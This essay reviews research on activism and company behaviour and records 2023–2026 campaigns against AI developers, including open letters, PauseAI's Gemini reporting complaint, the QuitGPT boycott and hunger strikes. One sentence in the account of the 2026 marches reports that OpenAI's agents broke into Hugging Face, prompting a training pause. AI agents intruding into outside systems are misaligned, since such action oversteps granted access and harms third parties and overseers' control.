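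Their most encouraging example is Nike, which resisted complaints about sweatshops for years. After protests at more than 40 universities, it adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999 and audited them more than 600 times over the next five years. It also set up a committee and began publishing reports in 2001. The audits count as a changed practice on the outcome scale, whether or not they helped the workers.

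Safety frameworks and safety committees might affect AI developers in the same way, by giving staff and outsiders a written commitment to cite. But many of the shareholder proposals in the study asked only for more disclosure. A developer with a committee may become more willing to publish test results without becoming more willing to pause.

### Settlement or co-optation

Companies also invite critics to work with them, and other critics may then stop protesting for two reasons. In a settlement, the company fixes the problem, so there is less to protest about. In co-optation, the company gives some critics a role that makes them or their friends less willing to protest, whether or not it fixes anything. *The Allies Of Others* (Odziemkowska, 2019) quotes an executive who wanted activist partners so that when people threw rocks, "they'll be hurled at someone else and not at us."

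Firms seem able to reduce activist pressure by collaborating with some advocacy groups. *Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024) covers 136 environmental groups and 600 American firms. Firms faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits if they collaborated with a group that had good connections in the movement or a reputation for confrontation. They also faced less criticism from others, such as the media.

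In an earlier version of the study, in Odziemkowska's dissertation, the average number of challenges to firms that collaborated fell only from 0.96 to 0.81. The timber company Weyerhaeuser saw no drop, while Coca-Cola saw an unusually large one after it began working on refrigeration with Greenpeace, which had campaigned against it. Other environmental groups had been challenging Coca-Cola about four times a year, and over the next four years they did so about once every two years.

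The dissertation also has some evidence on why the other groups challenged the company less. Some collaborations aimed to improve the company's own environmental performance, and others were directed outside the company. A partner's reputation for confrontation reduced other groups' challenges only in the second kind. If the groups had held back because they expected the company to improve, the reduction should have been larger in the first kind. Groups that shared a director with the partner also challenged the company less, by about the same amount in both kinds.

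This slightly favors co-optation, but Odziemkowska didn't test whether the companies changed their practices, so a group that had privately heard about real progress would look the same in the data as one that had been co-opted.

A patent study summarized by Católica Lisbon comes closer to measuring what companies did. Firms under pressure from activists produced more patents on the issues the activists cared about, but these were mostly small improvements on what the firms already knew. Firms that cooperated with activists produced more radical inventions. Both effects were weaker when a firm collaborated only after facing pressure, perhaps because some of those firms wanted the activists' reputation more than their ideas. Advocates who hope that protests will push a developer into working with an evaluator should therefore check whether the developer acts on the evaluator's findings.

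Cooperation can also hurt the activist group. Groups that had worked with BP lost contributions after its 2010 oil spill, according to Chicago Booth's *2017 - 18 Year in Review*. Elizabeth Pontikes, one of the researchers, says in UC Davis' *Bad Company* that activist groups then "pulled back on all collaborative efforts", not just those with oil companies. An evaluator that works with an AI developer takes a similar risk, because an accident at the developer could damage the evaluator's reputation even if its tests were good.

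The group's allies may object too. When the Canadian group Pollution Probe agreed to certify a grocery chain's products, Greenpeace demonstrated at the chain's stores. Odziemkowska found that pressure from radical groups failed to bring companies and moderate groups together when the radicals and moderates had few ties. AI risk advocates may have an advantage here because their field is small and people who disagree about strategy are often friends.

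### Whether moderates think more clearly

One of those people is Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies safety measures AI companies could adopt. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he calls people who advocate costly restrictions on AI, such as those at PauseAI and MIRI, "radicals", and people who look for cheap measures that companies might accept "moderates". These labels classify advocates by their demands, while the environmental studies mostly compare tactics. PauseAI, for example, makes a radical demand through fairly mild protests.

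Shlegeris argues that working as a moderate is better for a person's thinking. Staff at AI companies know the subject well enough to notice a bluff or a weak argument, but most politicians and members of the public don't. A moderate also makes specific requests and can see whether the company acts on them, while a radical may not find out that a supposed ally is only pretending to agree. Shlegeris admits that moderates can become too friendly with the companies, and thinks working inside one carries substantial risks to a person's judgment. He also says these advantages are not strong evidence that the moderates' overall strategy is right.

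The best reply is that company staff are not neutral. They can correct an advocate's mistakes about how a model works, but most of them have already decided that building it is acceptable, and their salaries depend on that decision. An advocate who has to persuade them will get excellent feedback on the details but much worse feedback on whether the company should be training the model at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection in the comments. He blamed the desire to seem moderate for two forecasts associated with Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work: a median date of 2050 for human-level AI and a 5% estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks both were badly wrong and that people who said so at the time were dismissed as extremists. Another commenter replied that someone can hold extreme beliefs and still pursue a moderate strategy, which was all Shlegeris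 had defended.

None of the comparative studies measured how clearly activists think, so they can't settle this. They are more relevant to another of Shlegeris's claims, that talking to companies directly is usually the best way to get small, cheap changes. Briscoe and colleagues' results support this to some extent, as do the interviews with responsible-AI staff, who mostly won changes that were easy for their companies to make. Neither gives much reason to expect that persuasion alone would win an expensive change.

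### Campaigns aimed at one company at a time

Some advocates want more groups that fall between research institutes and street protesters. These groups would have permanent staff and press particular companies for specific changes, starting with friendly meetings and turning to bad publicity if those failed. The model comes from animal welfare groups, which have won thousands of promises from food companies. Some of those groups work closely with the industry while others threaten it. This division of labor fits Briscoe and colleagues' good cop, bad cop account. It also fits the experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, in which cooperative activists got better offers when confrontational ones threatened more harm.

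The main objection is that a food company knows roughly what better eggs will cost, but a developer that falls behind its competitors might never catch up, and no campaign could threaten enough harm to make that risk worthwhile. Supporters of campaigns reply that competition also makes developers more vulnerable, because if a few weeks matter so much, a campaign that delays a company by that long is a serious threat.

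As in the bargaining models, this works only when meeting the demand would hurt the developer less than the campaign would. The threat of a three-week delay could win a one-week outside test, but not a six-month pause.

A campaign also needs specific demands. A promise to allow "independent audits" means little until someone decides who will audit which models. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that this problem will persist because the most useful policies keep changing with the technology. They depend, for example, on how competitive Chinese models are and how much of a model's ability comes from computing power used after training. A mass movement can't easily drop a demand it has spent years teaching its supporters.

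The writer Erik Hoel, whom Transformer quotes, argued in 2023 that advocates don't need a complete plan before they start a movement, since nobody had a foolproof plan for solving climate change in 1970 either. An AI campaign could also avoid part of the problem Leicht raises by asking developers to run whatever tests a trusted outside body approves. The tests could then change while the demand stayed the same. A demand for a pause is also easy to keep constant, but it is among the hardest to win.

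### Whether activism puts people off

*Don't associate AI safety with activism* objects to PauseAI's style. Its author shares the group's goal and likes its members, but worries that their slogans and protests remind people of activists who destroy artworks, block roads and lie about their opponents. The post acknowledges that PauseAI does none of these things, but its author fears the resemblance will make the public trust arguments about AI safety less. One commenter found the post too shallow to change their mind, and it offers no evidence about how the public sees PauseAI.

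The comparative studies point in different directions. Vasi and King's results suggest that financial analysts give less credence to protesters than to shareholders. But Odziemkowska and McDonnell found that a group's reputation for confrontation makes its cooperation more valuable to a company, presumably because other activists trust it not to go easy on anyone. If PauseAI endorsed a developer's safety measures, that might impress other critics more than an endorsement from a friendlier group would. Neither study measured how the general public reacts, which is the post's main concern.

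Transformer makes nearly the opposite case. It argues that experts raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action, and that a violent attack motivated by fear of AI may have been a foreseeable result. If so, advocates who avoid activism may leave angry people without a peaceful organization to join. But a single attack is weak evidence, and a larger movement might also attract more people like the attacker.

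## Experiments on public pressure and radical tactics

In experiments, researchers choose at random which companies to pressure. This can rule out the possibility, present in records of real campaigns, that activists picked companies that were about to change anyway. The other companies, called the control group, show what would probably have happened without the pressure.

### Public and private complaints

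Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, ran an experiment on public pressure involving 24,620 industrial plants in China. Meters at these plants publish emissions readings hourly, so local regulators could already see which ones broke the limits. More than a third of the plants still did so in 2019.

For eight months in 2020, the researchers checked the readings every day. Their response to a violation depended on the plant's group:

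- **Control (about one-seventh of plants).** They did nothing.
- **Private complaint (five-sevenths).** A volunteer complained to the local regulator by direct message, website or hotline, or phoned the company.
- **Public complaint (one-seventh).** A volunteer posted much the same complaint on Weibo, a social network similar to X, and tagged the regulator.

Plants in the control group broke the limits on 0.94% of days, or about three and a half days a year. Private complaints reduced that rate by 24% and public complaints by 62%. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulfur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12%, while private ones had no clear effect on it. These results count as changed practices on the outcome scale.

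Public complaints seem to have worked better because they worried the regulators. Officials told the researchers that local politicians wanted economic growth, which encouraged them to go easy on important companies, but that unrest over pollution could end their careers. To test this explanation, the researchers paid a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts. Regulators were about 40% more likely to reply to these posts and over 60% more likely to show that they had inspected the plant. Threatening in a private message to take the matter to higher officials made no clear difference.

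The companies themselves seem to have cared less about publicity. Those that sold finished goods didn't respond more strongly than the rest, though they might have had more reason to worry about their image.

This doesn't show that public pressure generally works better than private persuasion. The volunteers who phoned companies were strangers, whereas a safety researcher at an AI developer may have worked with the relevant manager for years. The requested change was also easy to make. Nearly all the large plants the researchers visited with inspectors already had the equipment needed to comply, but companies sometimes switched it off to save energy.

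The closest equivalent for an AI risk advocate might be a public complaint to California officials that a developer has broken the safety framework it wrote to comply with state law. But the advocate would need evidence, and AI developers publish nothing like hourly emissions readings. The experiment provides much less evidence about demands that companies have no legal duty to meet, such as a pause in training.

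### Questions and letters from investors

Other experiments put pressure on companies more directly. China's stock exchanges run websites where investors can question listed companies, which have to answer. In *Do firms respond to calls for environmental improvements made by retail investors?* (2024), Wong, Yu and colleagues used these sites to ask randomly chosen polluters to fix their violations. According to their preliminary draft, the average daily violation rate at the plants they asked about fell from 16.2% in the four weeks before the request to 12.0% over the next 12 weeks. The rate in the control group barely changed.

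The researchers also compared different requests. Violations fell most when the researchers publicized their concerns on the company's social media page. They fell least when the researchers asked the company to disclose how it would fix the problem, although this request increased environmental disclosure in annual filings the most. An advocate who asks an AI developer for a report may therefore get one without much change in the developer's conduct.

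He and Xiahou (2025), in *The Demand, Supply, and Market Responses of Corporate ESG Actions*, used the same kind of website to send 2,945 Chinese companies critical questions about their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Many companies replied in detail, and those that received questions later published more ESG reports and improved their performance. He and Xiahou concluded that companies did this mainly to impress investors, not because their managers cared about the issues. Share prices eventually rose after environmental and social questions but fell after governance questions, which investors took as a warning sign. Asking who at an AI developer can stop a release might therefore worry investors more than asking about AI's effects on society, though the experiment tested something very different.

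A letter can also have some effect if the sender has something the company wants. Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, worked with a firm that compiles stock indexes, which investment funds use to decide what to buy. Its chief executive wrote to the chairpersons of 300 companies, randomly chosen from 1,227, encouraging them to commit to setting a science-based climate target and explaining that they would need one to stay in the firm's climate indexes.

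A year later, 21.0% of these companies had made the commitment, compared with 15.7% of the control group. The letters therefore led about 16 companies, or one in 19, to commit. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 6% to 64% for the relative increase in a company's chance of committing.

The commitment was a promise to submit a target within two years, so it reaches only the second level of the outcome scale. Heeb and Kölbel think the letter worked because it combined a feasible request with a credible threat, and they warn against assuming that other letters would work too. They also left out 63 companies that a large investor coalition was already pressing in its campaign against the biggest emitters. The result is therefore weak evidence about the hardest targets, and AI developers are probably among them.

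There are too few frontier developers to repeat this experiment on them. Even a sample of large companies can be too small. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2024), in *Engagement Experiment*, registered a plan for a minority shareholder to ask 28 of 56 large companies to set up a board committee on ESG. If that request worked as well as the index firm's letter, it would persuade only one or two of the 28, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. Researchers could get a larger sample at AI developers by randomizing, for example, which employees receive an evaluator's report, but they would need the company's permission.

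### Do radicals help moderates?

Experiments on the public are much easier to run, and several test for a radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups help or hurt the standing of its moderate ones. In the bargaining model of moderate and radical groups, radicals help by threatening companies. They might also help by making moderates look reasonable to the public, or hurt the movement by making all of it look bad.

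*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had moderate or radical aims and whether it used moderate or radical tactics. The description of the second group, which was moderate, stayed the same.

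In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and pouring animal blood on meat trucks, and some activists advocated violence. In the climate change experiment, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The tactics made participants like the first group less but the second group slightly more.

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports partly similar results from two studies. Participants were randomly assigned to read a made-up newspaper article about two peaceful groups, two violent groups, or one of each. In the first study, 485 participants in the UK read about protests against a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. The violent activists harassed people and injured a security guard. In the second, 455 participants in the US read about protests against fracking.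 The violent activists rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property.

The table shows average support for the moderate group in each experiment. The last column gives the difference divided by the standard deviation, so that experiments with different scales can be compared.

| Experiment | Other group peaceful | Other group radical | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
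| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 3.36 | 4.12 | 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 3.56 | 3.83 | 0.16 (not statistically significant) |

An increase of 0.14 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th, while an increase of 0.50 would move them to the 69th. In the fracking study, the main effect was on the radicals. Participants' support for the violent group was 0.54 standard deviations lower when the other group was peaceful than when both were violent. The catering study found no clear effect like this. Dasch and colleagues suggest the difference might be because the fracking article said that the two groups had split over tactics.

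In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics increased support for the moderates, but radical aims did not. If the result carries over to AI, PauseAI's demand for a halt won't by itself make METR look more reasonable to the public.

Radical aims can also reduce support for the group that holds them. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals, and from 3.94 to 2.99 when it used radical tactics. But people may find it easier to imagine giving up more advanced AI than giving up meat.

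### Disruption, violence and support for the cause

These experiments mostly tested violence and property damage, so they can't show whether a peaceful blockade would have the same effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a more relevant experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, with a control group and four kinds of protest: a peaceful march, an occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation, and damage to infrastructure.

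The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, with larger reductions for more extreme protests. They did not increase support for moderate climate activists. This is a serious challenge to Simpson and colleagues' result, because the sample was probably large enough to detect an effect of the size they found. The results may differ because Simpson and colleagues' participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which the researchers acknowledge may have exaggerated the contrast.

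Other experiments also found that extreme tactics make activists unpopular, but found less harm to the cause. Nylund and colleagues gave 178 Australian students and 511 British adults descriptions of either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that the extreme tactics alienated people from the activists, but that Nylund's team found no evidence that they reduced support for climate action. Joly tested reactions to climate activists' mass blockades and also found that people disliked the tactics but didn't significantly change their minds about the goals.

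Stop AI or PauseAI would therefore probably lose public support if it turned to vandalism. It is much less clear whether METR or a policy group would gain or lose. The effect of a hunger strike is harder to predict because the strike mainly harms the striker, and none of these experiments included one.

### The Just Stop Oil survey

In November 2022, activists from the British group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for most of a week. The research group Social Change Lab knew about the plan in advance and commissioned surveys of the same people before and after. Its report, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, says that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9% in the second survey, which had 1,415 respondents. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later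 published the research in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

This was a real protest that people heard about in the normal way, which is a big advantage over made-up newspaper articles. But everyone in the country could hear about it, so there was no control group. The United Nations climate conference COP27 took place at the same time and could also have increased support for environmental groups. If the conference alone would have raised support by two percentage points, the protest added only 0.6 points. With random assignment, researchers could have subtracted the conference's effect, because it would have influenced both groups equally.

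Social Change Lab had a partial answer to this problem. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but not of climate policies. If the conference had caused both changes, one might expect support for climate policies to follow the same pattern. However, people who became more interested in environmental groups that month might have learned about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth as a result. The first survey might also have prompted people to compare the two groups.

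### From public opinion to a board's decision

Researchers have also begun to study how people respond to arguments about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 about how large the risk was and how much priority it deserved. It has the same weakness as the Just Stop Oil survey, and people who attend a talk on AI risk are not typical of the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines a survey with an experiment on which kinds of AI regulation the public prefers, but neither study tests for an effect on a company.

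Changing people's opinions may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 people on various subjects. The models increased the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes showed no correlation with their effects on actions. Most of the protest experiments measured only attitudes and stated intentions. An advocate who picks the message that does best in an opinion survey may therefore pick one that does little to get people to write to a senator.

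People who do act still have to reach somebody the company depends on. In the Chinese pollution experiment, that person was a regulator who could fine the plant, feared unrest and knew of a specific violation. An American attorney general might care about voters for similar reasons, but ten likes on a social media post would be weak evidence of voter anger. Voters would have to care enough about AI for it to affect elections, and the attorney general would need a law to enforce. Customers and recruits could pressure a developer even without a law, but only if enough of them were willing to go elsewhere.

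Public sympathy could also influence directors without threatening them, since they read the news. But directors probably know much more about METR and PauseAI than survey participants know about two fictional groups, so a contrast between METR and PauseAI is less likely to change their minds. Researchers could test this by having developers' staff read about either a peaceful or a disruptive protest and then judge the same evaluator's proposal.

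To win a long pause, public opinion would probably have to lead to a law that also bound the developer's competitors, or to a larger threat to the company's business than any these experiments tested.

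## Case records: protests, boycotts and open letters aimed at AI developers

The most direct evidence comes from the campaigns that AI risk advocates and their allies have run since 2023, since nobody has run a randomized campaign against a frontier developer. In most of these campaigns, the company conceded nothing. Where a company did change something, the dates can rule out some explanations, because a protest can't have caused a change that came before anyone planned the protest.

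### Open letters

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key company, and it wanted governments to step in if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Elon Musk.

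No developer agreed to pause, so the letter counts as having received a reply on the outcome scale. Sam Altman replied in April that the letter lacked technical detail, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. In May he told a Senate committee that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI therefore came close to doing what the signers wanted, but Altman was describing existing plans, and companies often need time between finishing one model and training the next. Google was training Gemini in May, and Musk announced xAI in July.

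In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed it. Some of the scientists who signed had also signed the pause letter, and the warning was at least as alarming, but this time nobody asked the three chief executives to do anything.

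In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a bigger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. This unusually wide range of signatories probably made the demand look more legitimate to politicians. No frontier developer accepted it, and a ban with no end date would hurt a developer far more than a six-month delay.

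Signatures also give a demand very little power unless the signers can withhold something developers need. In a forum post that quotes the 2023 demand, Alistair suggested pressing for it with pickets, mass protests and walkouts by AI researchers. A walkout would have been a much more serious threat than signatures, since developers can't easily replace those researchers.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

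PauseAI asked for much less in its 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had joined other companies in promising to test its models for severe risks and to be open about who was involved in the testing. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a safety report.

About three weeks later Google published a six-page model card, a document that describes a model and its tests. PauseAI's protest can't have prompted this, because it came more than two months later and Google had already said on April 2 that the report was forthcoming, according to Fortune (2025). Reporters' questions may have sped up the release. On April 28 Google added a mention of outside testers without naming them. PauseAI complained that Google still didn't name them in its reports over the next two months, or disclose whether any government had tested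 the models.

At the end of June, PauseAI marched to DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls it the group's biggest protest yet, though only a little over 60 people came. Google did not comment. PauseAI then took the complaint to politicians, and on August 29 it published an open letter to Hassabis. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties as signatories, including a former defence secretary. They asked Google to do three things:

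- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish timelines for its safety reports;
- say which governments and outside groups tested each model, and when.

Google did respond to this letter. It said it was keeping its commitments, but confirmed to TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute had not had access to the model before its release. The parliamentarians therefore got one of the facts they wanted, but no promise that Google would publish such facts in the future.

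It is debatable whether Google broke its promises. It promised to report on a model's capabilities but set no deadline, so a late report may have violated only the spirit of that promise. PauseAI has a stronger case on testing, because Google promised to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved and then would not answer direct questions about it.

Google's practice changed later that year. When it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that the AI Security Institute had received early access and named three companies that had assessed the model, which was close to what the parliamentarians had asked for. But California had enacted SB 53 in September, and from January 2026 that law would require large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new frontier model. Google had also signed a European code of practice with its own reporting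 rules. The letter may have helped, but the coming legal duty gave Google a good reason to start early.

### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

The clearest change in any of these cases followed a dispute over military contracts. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to sign unless the terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the Trump administration then canceled the company's government contracts and labeled it a "supply-chain risk".

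Altman had said publicly that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed on February 27, OpenAI made a deal that allowed the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", subject to existing law on surveillance and weapons.

The backlash was fast. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on February 28 from the previous day. QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott OpenAI, was already running and benefited from the anger. Its organizers told the whistleblower support group Psst.org, in *Raving Against the Machine*, that they had started it because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports Trump. They want OpenAI's executives to stop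 such donations and the company to prohibit the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They say they are not against AI, so they are at most partial allies of people who want to stop its development.

On March 2 OpenAI announced new contract language. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from commercial sources. The original contract had mentioned only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that this would have left out location and browsing data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

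Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance terms a significant improvement but noted that the new clauses did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Other lawyers questioned whether anyone could enforce the clauses, and The Intercept (2026) thought OpenAI's muddled explanations raised further doubts about its willingness to do what the government wanted. A clause against "intentional" surveillance also leaves room to argue about intent. If the Pentagon honors the clauses, they are a change in practice, but outsiders can't check what happens on classified networks. It is safer to count them as a contractual promise, which is still worth more than a promise in a blog post.

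#### How many people joined

QuitGPT's organizers estimate that they directly caused a little over 200,000 cancellations, far fewer than the campaign's public totals might suggest. On March 2 it claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, and it later raised the total to 4.5 million. *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the 1.5 million included people who had shared a post or signed up on the website, as well as those who had canceled a subscription. The organizers gave their lower estimate in an interview with Psst.org, whose introduction to the interview credits the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel.

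Even that figure is unverified. If it is right, and everyone who canceled was paying $20 a month, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year in revenue. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported 900 million weekly users, which would be 4,500 for every cancellation. The organizers also claim to have reduced OpenAI's "market cap" by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so it is unclear what this means.

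King's research suggests that boycotts work more through a company's reputation than its sales, so small losses don't prove that the boycott failed. Executives also couldn't know on March 1 how long the uninstalls would continue. Claude, Anthropic's rival to ChatGPT, had just reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time.

#### What the staff did

Pressure from OpenAI's own employees explains the change at least as well. Staff at OpenAI and Google began signing an open letter in support of Anthropic's limits before OpenAI made its deal. More than 200 had signed by February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by March 10. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reported that workers at other companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, signed letters too. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher,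 wrote publicly that the deal wasn't worth it.

Altman admitted to employees in an internal message that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the deal, and he later shared the message publicly. Writing to employees first suggests he was worried about their reaction, though he also answered critics on X. QuitGPT rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters on March 3, a day after the company announced the new terms, so the rally can't explain them, although the boycott might.

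The change was also easy for OpenAI to make because the Pentagon was willing to accept it. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." OpenAI kept the contract, and QuitGPT's other demands, on weapons and donations, went unmet. The staff, the users and the rival company pushed in the same direction within three days, so it is impossible to say how much each mattered.

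### Marches, occupations and hunger strikes

People who demanded a halt in person have won much less. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. He ended it after 30 days. Other activists fasted for a shorter time outside DeepMind in London. Several news outlets covered the strikes, but neither company responded, according to UnHerd (2026).

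Michaël Trazzi, one of the London hunger strikers, asked only that Hassabis say DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if its competitors agreed to do the same. The bargaining models suggest that a company gives up little by making such a promise if it doubts the others will ever agree. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country took part, and he said he thought he would. He may have held this view before the strike, since he had long called for international cooperation on AI. His answer did not commit Google to anything, but it is the closest anyone has come to meeting a hunger striker's demand.

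The protests of 2026 were larger. On July 11, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to call for an end to the AI race, according to Hunter (2026), in *Photos*. OpenAI paused some of its training the following month. But its agents had broken into Hugging Face between the march and the pause, and that explains the pause far better than the march does.

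On August 10, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's Washington office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the climate group Sunrise Movement organized the action with QuitGPT. The students carried signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator", and the wider campaign called on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". Police arrested 13 of the students after two hours. OpenAI could have met the protesters' demands only in part, because they were mainly asking politicians to break with the industry.

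The "Freeze AI Now" walkout on October 20 was also aimed at Congress. Its organizer, Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions, wanted a freeze on AI development to give the public and Congress time to set rules. Protesters rallied in 50 American cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's headquarters, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Fifty small rallies probably matter more to members of Congress, who have constituents in those cities, than to OpenAI.

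On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train better versions of themselves. Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). There was also a protest in New York.

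The timing was good for publicity but poor for worrying investors. King and a colleague found that protests hurt share prices more when they revealed something unexpected. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," so the protesters were repeating a warning that shareholders had read before they bought.

Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. Callender named eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reported that the conditions included Anthropic stopping work on recursive self-improvement, ending all AI training, spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for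 a treaty, and adding a message titled "AI might kill everyone" to all its products.

A second person joined on the second day. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis and that Callender was still fasting on December 2, the tenth day. The product warning is by far the easiest of these demands to carry out. It would take an engineer an afternoon, but it could drive away customers and would make the company look as though it gave in to hunger strikes. Offering a list was still a sensible tactic, since it gives Anthropic a way to end the strike without shutting down its research. A more modest item, such as a meeting with executives or a published answer to a specific question, would have been a better test of whether the strike had any influence.

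Some of these tactics harmed the activists much more than the companies. A blocked door or a two-hour protest in a lobby is a nuisance to a large company. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reported that Wynd Kaufmyn received a 14-day jail sentence over an AI protest.

### The threat to OpenAI's offices

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it believed a former member of Stop AI wanted to physically harm its employees. The company told staff to stay inside, and advised them to take off their badges and avoid clothing with its logo when they left. Stop AI said the man, one of its co-founders, had assaulted another member and made statements that led the group to fear he would get a weapon. It said it had expelled him and warned the police and OpenAI's security staff.

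Stop AI restated its commitment to nonviolence and said it wished no harm to anyone, including people who develop superintelligence. PauseAI, a separate organization, already barred violence and lawbreaking at its protests. Both positions made sense under salience theory, since any link to violence would damage the groups' legitimacy. Stop AI also gave up any advantage it might have gained from the company's fear when it reported its former member.

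The lockdown probably did considerable damage to Stop AI's legitimacy inside OpenAI, though nobody measured how the company's managers viewed the group before and after. An employee who has had to hide a badge on the way home is unlikely to stop and talk to the next protester, even one from PauseAI. The police seem to have distinguished more sharply between protesters. A year later they gave the four people arrested at Anthropic a ticket and a court date and planned to release them, which is an ordinary way to treat civil disobedience.

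The threat also had no visible effect on what OpenAI built. The company responded by protecting its offices, as one would expect of a company facing a threat with no demand it could reasonably meet.

### Does salience or cost explain the results?

Advocates with narrow demands got more than those who wanted developers to stop. But those with narrow demands also tended to have more influence, so the comparison is unfair. The table separates the two factors as far as possible. The attributes are rough judgments based on what each group had before the outcome.

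| Demand | Attributes of those making it | Cost to the developer | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a statement on extinction risk (2023) | Legitimacy, urgency | Almost none | Three chief executives signed |
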